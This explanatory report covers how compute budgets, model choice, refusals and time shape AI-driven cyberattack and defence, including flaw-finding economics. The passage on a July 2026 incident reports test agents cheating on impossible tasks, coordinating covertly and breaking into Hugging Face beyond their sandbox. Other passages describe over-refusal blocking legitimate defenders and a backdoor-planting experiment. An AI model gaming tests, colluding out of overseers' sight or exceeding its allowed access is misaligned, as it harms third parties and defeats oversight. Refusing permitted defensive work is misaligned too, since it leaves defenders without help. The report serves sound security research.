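Models may also have seen the answers in training, because Splunk published the investigation data in 2017. Kassianik and colleagues checked by giving six models the questions without logs or tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Extra compute helps little on a question whose answer the model already remembers. DeepSeek v4 Flash wasn't one of the six, so it's unclear how much memory affected its scores.

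The scoring also gives less credit for persistence. After a wrong answer, the agent receives a hint that reduces the points for a later correct answer. These penalties can't be the whole explanation either, since DeepSeek v4 Flash answered a slightly smaller share of questions correctly under the doubled cap, even with the penalties ignored.

Kassianik and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. An attacking agent can use extra budget to try another approach and recover from a false start. An investigating agent often spends it on further searches after it has already overlooked the important evidence. It may have no sign that it missed anything, whereas an attacker that hasn't found the flag has a clear sign that it isn't finished. AISI similarly finds that extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its own work.

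If that is right, the result shouldn't extend to all of defence. Investigating a past break-in is only one part of defence, and some other parts give feedback much as attack does. For example, a defender can run a repaired program to see whether the old attack still works, or scan a firewall to see what it lets through. In an account of using models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, AISI suggests that larger token budgets could find more of them. It bases that expectation on its research into attack, not on a measurement of defence.

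### When the limit stops the defender from finishing

A larger budget clearly helps on a different defensive task. In each of the 50 tasks in CTI-REALM, an agent reads a report about an intrusion, searches a store of logs for traces of it, and writes a rule that would detect it. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on it in October 2026. The benchmark's usual rules allow an agent 70 messages per task. An agent that runs out scores zero for the task, even if it has already done parts of it.

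Garg and colleagues raised the limit to as many as 300 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which gained nothing from a higher cap on the Splunk investigations, improved from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. It ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks under the 70-message limit and on none with a limit of 250.

The extra budget probably raised the score by letting the agent finish more tasks, rather than by improving its work. The mean of 0.51 included 12 zeros, so the 38 completed tasks averaged about 0.67. If the other 12 had gone equally well, the overall score would also have been 0.67, a little above the 0.62 the agent actually scored with the extra budget. So extra budget helped a lot until the agent could submit an answer. The study doesn't show that it would have helped beyond that point, since an agent that submits early leaves the rest of its budget unspent.

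Garg and colleagues find that higher spending brings no measurable improvement among the best models. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 for about $2, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50. Because this compares models with different prices, it shows that an expensive model isn't necessarily a better defender, but not whether either model would improve if it had to spend twice as long checking its rules.

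These results suggest that a defensive task may need a certain minimum number of tokens, beyond which more make little difference. An exercise that gives the defender less than that minimum would make defence look much weaker than it is.

### The cost of making a model harder to attack

Defenders can also use compute before an attack, by training a model to resist it. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that fool a model and then train it on them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed experiments by Howe and colleagues on eight sizes of text classifier, the largest about 340 times the size of the smallest. Canale asked how much compute it took to reduce the success rate of a fixed type of attack on a spam filter to 10%.

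The compute needed to protect a model grew as the model's size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Compute for initial training grows in proportion to model size, so protection's share of the total fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

That is encouraging for defenders, but only within narrow limits. The preprint has a single author, and the models are tiny by current standards. The training method also changed with model size, which may have overstated the compute needed to protect the small models and so lowered the exponent. More importantly, the attacker's effort stayed the same. Canale notes that in the original experiments, attackers who increased their compute outpaced adversarial training.

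In one of Canale's own experiments, the defender's knowledge mattered more than the amount of training. He planted a backdoor in models of five sizes, so that a hidden trigger in the input made them misbehave. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor at every size with between 128 and 256 training examples, but one who didn't know it failed at four of the five sizes even with 4,096. Similarly, in the log investigations, more effort did little for an agent looking in the wrong place.

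None of this measures inference compute, and defending a spam filter is different from defending a network. The exponent of 0.60 describes how the resources needed for protection grow with model size, so it can't be used to estimate how a defender's chance of success grows with its token budget.

### Why equal budgets can favour either side

The difference in how much each side gains from compute matters because it can change who wins when budgets are equal. A simple formula shows how. Let A be the attacker's budget and D the defender's, both in millions of tokens, and let P be the attacker's chance of success:

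P = A^α / (A^α + k·D^δ)

The exponent α describes how quickly the attacker's strength grows with its budget, and δ does the same for the defender. Doubling a side's budget doubles its strength if the exponent is 1, multiplies it by about 1.5 if the exponent is 0.6, and by only about 1.15 if the exponent is 0.2. The constant k covers everything else that favours the defender, such as a head start, a better model or a well-configured network. When each side has 1 million tokens, P is 1/(1 + k), so the attacker wins half the time if k is 1 and one time in 11 if k is 10.

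Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.6, δ is 0.2 and k is 1. The table shows what happens when both sides have the same budget, and how large a budget the defender would need to bring the odds back to even.

| Budget on each side | Attacker's chance of success | Defender's budget for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50% | 1 million |
| 10 million tokens | 72% | 1 billion |
| 100 million tokens | 86% | 1 trillion |

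The attacker's chance rises from 50% to 86% even though the two budgets are equal in every row. When the attacker's budget goes up tenfold, the defender's must go up a thousandfold to hold the attacker's chance steady. At the DeepSeek V4-Pro price given earlier, the attacker's 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 and the defender's trillion about $12,000.

The last column leads to the break-even ratio, which is the defender's budget divided by the attacker's at which the attacker succeeds half the time. Setting A^α equal to k·D^δ and solving for D/A gives:

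break-even ratio = k^(−1/δ) × A^(α/δ − 1)

In the example, this ratio is A², so it is 1 when the attacker has 1 million tokens, 100 at 10 million and 10,000 at 100 million. The ratio stays constant as budgets grow only if α and δ are equal. If δ is larger, the ratio falls, and larger equal budgets favour the defender. Swapping the two exponents in the example would cut the attacker's chance at 100 million tokens each from 86% to 14%.

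It is uncertain which exponent is larger in reality, but the scores from Kassianik and colleagues allow a rough guess. Against a fixed target, the formula makes the odds of success, P/(1 − P), proportional to the budget raised to the exponent. When the cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10, Claude Opus 4.8's odds on the attack puzzles rose from about 1.25 to 2.9, which implies an exponent of about 0.9. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. On the investigations, it gives about 0.4 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and zero for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

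Using odds also accounts for points being harder to gain near 100%. GPT-5.5's larger gain on investigation then disappears, and its two exponents are about equal. So these tests give some evidence that attack gains more from compute, but they are a weak basis for a general conclusion. The calculation assumes that agents used their full caps and treats shares of points as chances of success. The tests also cover only one kind of defensive work, and neither side faced an opponent.

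A strong defence can have a low δ. On the 30-machine network, a central defender stopped the attacker completely for $1.31, so a larger budget couldn't have improved its score. In the formula, such a defender has a high k because it is strong from the start, and a low δ because it gains little from spending more. If k is 10 in the invented example, the defender is the favourite until each side has about 316 million tokens, and the attacker is the favourite after that.

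The smooth curve is also a simplification. Real tasks have thresholds, such as the 30 million tokens that models needed to finish The Last Ones, and the exponents may change as budgets grow. A larger budget can even do harm: the unlimited-AI team at the collegiate competition shut down its own services. A formula fitted to small budgets could therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

For these reasons, "equal budgets" is ambiguous unless the designer says how large they are. With k at 10, the attacker would win 9% of matches if each side had 1 million tokens and 61% if each had 1 billion. Organisers who ran only one of these contests would reach opposite conclusions about which side has the advantage, depending on which they ran, and could truthfully report equal resources in either case.

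## What if one side has a better model, fewer refusals or more time?

Some of the advantages that the constant k stands for can matter more than the token budget, especially a better model, fewer restrictions on using it, and more time.

### Who gets which model

An exercise can assign models in four ways, each of which fits a different real situation.

| Assignment | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
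| Same model on both sides | Both sides buy the best model on the market, or a company uses copies of a model to guard against a copy that misbehaves |
| Stronger model attacks | An AI that its developer has not released attacks organisations that can use only released models |
| Stronger model defends | Criminals with a freely downloadable model attack a company that has early access to a better one |
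| Same model, different restrictions | The attacker has got round the model's refusals, while the defender uses it under the normal rules |

Which model is stronger can depend on the role. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the attack puzzles and worse on the investigations. Each model would be in its better role if GPT-5.5 attacked and Claude Opus 4.8 defended, and in its worse role if they swapped.

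Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, changed the defenders' model while the attackers always used the same low-cost one. In their simulated physical game, four defenders guard an area for 40 seconds against two or four attackers, and language models choose both sides' actions. When one commander directed all the defenders, giving the commander a much better model cut the share of games with a successful intrusion by 12 percentage points, or by 30 points when one defender was sending false reports.

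Organising the defenders differently helped about as much. With the low-cost model throughout, intruders got through in 32% of games when a commander directed the defenders and in 15% when the defenders divided the tasks by auction. The game is deliberately simple and has little to do with computer networks, so the effects may not be the same size there. But the results show that a team with the better model can lose part of its advantage through poor organisation.

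### When extra tokens can't make up for a weaker model

Giving more tokens to the side with the weaker model can compensate for the difference if that model succeeds occasionally, because repeated attempts raise its overall chance of success. But if a single attempt has no chance of success, more attempts won't help.

The small model alias2-mini, for example, captured no flags on the eight undefended networks described earlier. If it attacked those networks in an exercise, the defender would probably win by doing nothing. The exercise would also have no break-even ratio, because the attacker would succeed less than half the time even against a defender with no budget.

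Gaps between models can be very large on hard tasks. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes its results from May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. Two of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early because they judged that the flaw couldn't be exploited, and a larger budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped.

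A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It might also succeed with longer attempts, since some tasks need a minimum number of tokens. Evaluators can therefore report that a model failed at every budget they tried, but this doesn't prove that it would fail at a larger one.

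### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. The attackers had the stronger model and fewer restrictions, so the case combines two of the assignments in the table.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it never meant to release. To measure the most the models could do, it reduced their refusals and switched off its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of the agents also had far larger token allowances than its products have.

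The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents received impossible tasks, which neither OpenAI nor the makers of ExploitGym had intended, and began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

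Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face's services. OpenAI found that the internal model carried out most of the attack, and that the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Both companies first thought the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

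Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion from the defenders' side. The company's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the attackers had done, staff then sent records of the attack to leading models through their providers' commercial services. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

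Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Agents using GLM-5.2 analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

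The attackers had a stronger model, fewer restrictions, hundreds of agents and large token allowances all at once, so we can't tell from the incident how much any one of these helped. It's also unclear whether the refusals affected the outcome. They delayed the analysis, but Hugging Face had a capable replacement model and doesn't report that the attackers did more damage because of the delay.

Willison argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe, because they keep defenders from using the best models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar case for open models in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He isn't neutral, because his business depends on open models. However, Hugging Face said in its disclosure that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models,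 and advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

Restrictions can also hold an attacker back. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran its agents with the instructions and control software of its coding product, Codex. In some cases, their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. An exercise that switches these measures off shows what the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model in normal use would attempt an attack.

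A larger token budget may make an agent more likely to try an attack, as well as more likely to succeed. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join the message board where the attack began.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Refusals can make a capable attacker look incompetent. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at the attack puzzles and none of the 93 attempts at the investigations. Each refusal on the puzzles counted as a failure, so it scored 9.4%, far below much weaker models.

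GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.4% on 117 attempts comes to 11 solved, which is also the number of attempts it didn't refuse. It apparently solved every puzzle it agreed to try. It may have agreed mainly to the easier or less suspicious ones, so this doesn't prove that it could have solved the rest. Still, the score measures OpenAI's policy as well as the model's skill. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the same puzzles because it refused all 117 attempts.

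The researchers repeated the tests after OpenAI had verified their account, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score rose to 87.2%. They warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, since the date and possibly the provider's systems had also changed. Something other than refusals evidently changed, because the model's score on the investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, although it hadn't refused any of them before. Fewer refusals probably still explain most of the gain on the attack puzzles, because refusals had accounted for every earlier failure there.

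If organisers had put GPT-5.6 Sol on both sides, using the ordinary account, the attacker might have refused most of its work, and the defender would have got credit for those refusals. Organisers can avoid this mistake by reporting refusals separately from failed attempts.

A model that accepts every defensive task in a test may still refuse a real defender. The investigations used logs from a staged break-in, whereas Hugging Face was submitting live attack material in bulk. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many defenders at high rates.

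### Better access for defenders

AI companies also try to give defenders the advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations.

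The current model for vetted defenders is Mythos 5.2. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. It says Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. So a vetted defender's advantage over an ordinary customer comes from what Anthropic permits, as in the last row of the table of assignments.

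OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company says it wants trusted defenders to have the most advanced AI before attackers use such systems on a large scale. The terms that OpenAI had in place at the end of November 2026 vary with the level of access:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
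| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved organisations. Approved users also have to turn on access for each request or project, and some safeguards still apply. A company that first applies during an attack could therefore get access too late. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in.

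Some defenders also get help with the cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes six months of subsidised access for these and similar organisations. The $1 billion covers training and technical support as well as credits, so it isn't all compute. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the company earlier offered up to $1 million in credits after attacks on American water systems.

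The advantage these programmes give depends on what attackers can get without permission. Open-weight models are one source, and the best of them are nearly as good as closed models on short tasks. Kassianik and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Flash did equally well on the attack puzzles, and that GPT-5.5 solved only about three more of the 39 than either.

Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026, but ExploitGym had already reported results for GPT-5.5 in May. By this measure, open-weight models were at least two months behind. The real lag could be much longer. GPT-5.5 failed only when it refused, which happened seven times, so the puzzles are too easy to show how far ahead the leading models are. The puzzles are also short, and a weaker model may fall further behind over an attack with many steps.

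GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had to use, scored 68% on the investigations, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.8. Memorised answers may explain part of that gap, but a defender who must rely on an open-weight model because better ones refuse may get weaker analysis.

Early access helps defenders less against a misaligned AI inside the company that built it. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so no defender outside OpenAI could have had access to it. An exercise meant to represent that situation should give the attacker the stronger model, however much access programmes expand.

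### Length, head start and speed

The time limit can change which side wins. In 2024, METR's *RE-Bench* gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly beat them. When both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Reporting only one of these limits could have made either side look better.

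Those results come from 2024 models, which started quickly but gained less from more time. Current agents can keep making progress for much longer on at least some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Zero Energy network. No human experts took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether people would still win a long contest.

An exercise between attackers and defenders has three separate time settings. Its length determines when the attacker must stop. The defender's head start determines how much it can do before the attack begins, and speed determines how much each side gets done per minute. Adding agents can make a side faster without increasing its total tokens.

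Suppose an attack takes 100 million tokens and one agent processes 1,000 tokens a second. This pace is realistic, since GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 1,300 a second in its median run on Zero Energy, including the text it read. One agent would need about 28 hours to complete the attack. If 100 agents could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 17 minutes. They would use the same total number of tokens, so the attack would cost the same at a fixed price per token.

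Few jobs divide perfectly. If N is the number of tokens, r is one agent's speed, n is the number of agents and s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, the time needed is:

T = (N / r) × (s + (1 − s) / n)

With s at 5%, the 100 agents would need about an hour and 40 minutes instead of 17 minutes. METR found that agents working together in the Hugging Face attack reached some goals they couldn't have reached alone. It also quotes reasoning in which the agent coordinating many of the others complained of too much duplicated effort. So the agents did divide the work, though not perfectly.

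Now suppose the attacker has an hour and a fixed token budget, however many agents it uses. The defender has a 30-minute head start and needs 50 minutes to secure the network. A single attacking agent would run out of time. A hundred agents that divided the work perfectly would finish 47 minutes after the defender started, three minutes before the network was secure. If the head start were ten minutes longer, the defender would finish first. The attacker would also lose if 5% of its work had to happen in sequence, because the hour would run out.

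A limit on total tokens doesn't limit speed. To limit speed, the organisers would have to cap the number of agents working at once or the hardware available at any moment. Running 100 agents together takes roughly 100 times more computing capacity than running one, but for a hundredth of the time.

Speed can also cost extra. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for the fast mode of Mythos 5.2, so a fixed budget buys only half as many tokens. In the AISI example from the previous section, halving the tokens would lower an attacker's chance of success by a little over five percentage points. An attacker might accept that if it expected a defender to respond soon. On a static range, it would gain nothing by finishing sooner unless the time limit was tight.

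Designers can remove speed from a contest if they only want to compare decisions. Ullah and colleagues paused their game while a model generated its answer. This typically took two seconds, but only a tenth of a second passed in the game. Pausing is fair to slow models but would be misleading in a forecast, because a real attacker wouldn't wait.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent, though their average pace was modest for such a large group. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over just under 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the average hides any bursts of activity.

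The speed of a defence also depends on people. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI received an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June and traced the activity to that test, but its on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. An exercise in which AI defenders can act without approval could make a defence look much faster than it would be at a company where people make those decisions.

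## How much must a defender spend to find flaws before an attacker does?

Defenders can search their software for flaws and repair them before anyone attacks. Attackers can search the same software for flaws to exploit. An attacker may need only one flaw, and the defender has to find it without knowing which one the attacker will use.

### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the problem with two invented characters. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian has to find its bugs before Paddy does. The software has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of testing laboratories, which together give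 him ten million hours a year.

With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy can expect to find one in a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Brian's ten million hours would yield only about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, and he would need 100 million hours to get the results Anderson gives. The conclusion holds either way, because Brian works at least 10,000 times as long as Paddy and probably still hasn't found Paddy's bug.

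### The chance that the defender missed something

Suppose the software has N flaws and each takes M hours to find, on average. The attacker searches for a hours and the defender for d hours. If both search at random, the attacker finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−a/M), and the defender misses it with probability e^(−d/M). Multiplying these together and then by N gives the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed:

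λ = N(1 − e^(−a/M))e^(−d/M)

The chance that there is at least one such flaw is then approximately:

P = 1 − exp(−λ) = 1 − exp(−N(1 − e^(−a/M))e^(−d/M))

If Brian did nothing, Paddy would have a 63.2% chance of holding a usable bug after a year. Brian's ten million hours reduce that to 62.8%. He would need 2.25 billion hours, or about 2.25 million times as many as Paddy, to reduce it to 10%.

A smaller system might have 100 flaws that each take 100,000 hours to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours would again expect to find about one, but the defender needs only about 225 times the attacker's hours to cut the attacker's chance of finding a remaining flaw to 10%. The break-even ratio of defender hours to attacker hours is about 36 for this system and 367,000 for Anderson's.

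To reach 10% against an attacker who expects to find one flaw, the defender must already know nearly nine in ten of the flaws the attacker might find. A defender who searches at random can do that only by finding nearly nine in ten of all the flaws in the system, which takes longer when there are more of them. So a defender with 1,000 times the attacker's resources would be fairly safe in the small system but almost helpless in the large one.

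The formula assumes that the two sides search independently and with equal skill, and that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. It also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that no new ones appear, and that any flaw the defender misses counts as a win for the attacker.

Anderson considered three ways the defender's position might improve. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy would need 100 helpers to expect to find one that does, and the defender's factor would fall to 22,500. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove half the bugs, but that would lower the factor only to about 1.6 million. Software companies could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, but Anderson doubted that they would, because it would make applications harder to develop.

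### Must defenders outspend attackers in tokens?

Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026) proposes a much simpler rule: to secure a system, defenders must use more tokens looking for ways in than attackers will. He compares this to the proof-of-work used by some cryptocurrencies, where success depends on computation. His evidence is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where models were still improving at 100 million tokens. He puts the price of one attempt of that size at $12,500, and of all ten at $125,000.

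The $12,500 price comes to $125 per million tokens. AISI's runs of the same length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 each, presumably because providers charge little for text that an agent rereads. Mythos Preview was more expensive, but $12,500 is still probably far too high.

A more serious problem is that AISI's test didn't measure the search for flaws in software. The agents attacked a network that AISI had built with a way through. The results show how much further an attacker gets with more tokens, but not how many unknown flaws a model finds per token in a piece of software. Nobody used any tokens on defence, so the results also can't show how many tokens a defender needs to match an attacker.

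*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws, and they tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real flaws that AISLE's own system had found earlier. Each model scanned the code four times. On average, one scan found 68% of the flaws that the same model found across all four scans, so quadrupling the number of scans increased the number of flaws found by only about half.

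If all flaws were equally hard to find, one scan would have found only about a third of what four scans found. Evidently models find some flaws nearly every time and others very rarely, which contradicts one of the formula's assumptions. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, so returns might diminish more slowly in a search of a whole project. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* against treating such tests as discovery, since much of the cost of finding a flaw comes from not knowing where to look.

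Breunig's rule would often set the defender's spending too low even if the outcome depended only on how many tokens each side spent. In the 100-flaw system, if an attacker spends 1,000 hours and the defender spends slightly more, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed.

### When a better model matters more than more tokens

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, argues on his blog, antirez, against the proof-of-work comparison. Enough computation is certain to solve a proof-of-work puzzle. With software, he argues, repeated runs of a model soon exhaust the paths it can explore, and the limit is then the model's intelligence. He concludes that the side with better models, and earlier access to them, will win.

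Sanfilippo's example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system. The code fails to check the start of a range of data. This is dangerous only when combined with an arithmetic overflow and a branch of the program that should never run in that situation. He tried the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B and found that it sometimes flagged one of these pieces without identifying how they fit together.

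Security companies got mixed results with the same flaw. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE reports that GPT-OSS 120B worked out the full attack in a single run, while another small model, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as safe. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that five models, which had to read the whole file, gave no completely correct answer in eight runs each.

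Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much help the models get, since AISLE isolated the relevant code for them first. These results don't prove that a weaker model would fail with an unlimited budget, but they support Sanfilippo's view that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also supports that view. It gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

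In the formula, a flaw that the defender's model can't find has an infinite M for the defender. Suppose five of the 100 flaws are like this, but the attacker's model can find them as easily as the rest. An attacker with 100,000 hours then has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the five, however much the defender spends.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Pesoli and colleagues object to counting tokens for a different reason. They argue that AI has made finding flaws so cheap that the defender's later work is becoming the bottleneck: checking each reported flaw, deciding how serious it is, and writing, testing and releasing a repair.

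Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. The run that found the flaw Sanfilippo discusses cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In an earlier project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of possible flaws in its Firefox browser, and Mozilla accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. If an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. This is the researchers' illustration, not Mozilla's actual bill, but it shows that people's time can easily cost more than tokens.

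By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes, about 6% of the number reported.

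Slow repair limits what searching can achieve. If the defender finds every flaw but repairs only a share f of them before the attacker can use them, a share 1 − f stays open. With f at 6%, finding every flaw would reduce the attacker's chance in the examples above only from 63% to 61%. To reduce it to 10%, the defender would have to repair about 90% of the flaws in time. The 6% figure is an early snapshot and some repairs were surely on their way, so the long-run share should be higher. Mozilla, which has a large engineering team, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone.

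Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start discarding them automatically. Something similar has now happened to programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source programme on 1 October 2026 after a surge of invalid ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

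Better reports don't remove the burden on maintainers. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes that curl now receives many good reports and that each takes hours or days to assess, though the repair is usually quick. Some companies therefore check their findings before sending them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

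### Sharing the cost and adding layers

One repair can protect everyone who uses the software, so defenders can share the search for flaws. In the 100-flaw system, 225 organisations could together reach the 10% target if each spent as much as the attacker. Anderson's system would need more than two million organisations.

Breunig draws the same lesson for open-source software, whose users can share the cost of securing it. He adds that a widely used program is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five industry projects, all announced between May and July 2026, that aim to help maintainers handle flaws found by AI.

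Users don't automatically pool their spending. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using them to attack someone else. Governments may also prefer to keep a flaw secret. An American agency that reported a flaw to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans but lose the chance to spy on far more people abroad.

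Defenders can also arrange their systems so that a single missed flaw isn't enough for a breach. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a target behind several layers of defence, all of which an attack must get through. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five independent attacks have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a breach. With 20 layers, it would take about 21,000 attacks to reach the same risk.

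The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently and that attackers don't learn. If a layer stays broken once an attacker gets past it, Lohn's formula gives an average of only about 13 attempts to defeat all ten layers. The defence then depends on noticing the attacker during those attempts and repairing the broken layers.

### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

A defender who tends to find the same flaws as the attacker needs to find only the flaws the attacker's methods would turn up, rather than nearly all of them. Reported rates of overlap vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

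| Source | Who searched | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Threatpost | People attacking and defending young software | 9% |
| Threatpost | People attacking and defending mature products | 0.8% |
| Mitchell | Three AI models, each searching whole projects | About 16% between any two |
| Simecek and colleagues | Ten AI models, told which files to examine | At least 66% between any two |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | The same AI model five times, flaws that a conventional scanner also reports | 85% appear in all five scans |
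| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | The same AI model five times, all other findings | 14% appear in all five scans |

Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports the figures for people, which come from the security researcher Katie Moussouris. They predate current AI and may be partly estimates, since they are based on a model of the market for flaws. Such low overlap is close to Anderson's assumption of independent search.

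The 16% comes from a November 2026 test by the software security company Echo, described in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one of the models, 20 by two and one by all three. These counts imply that when one model found an issue, the chance that a given other model also found it was about 16% on average.

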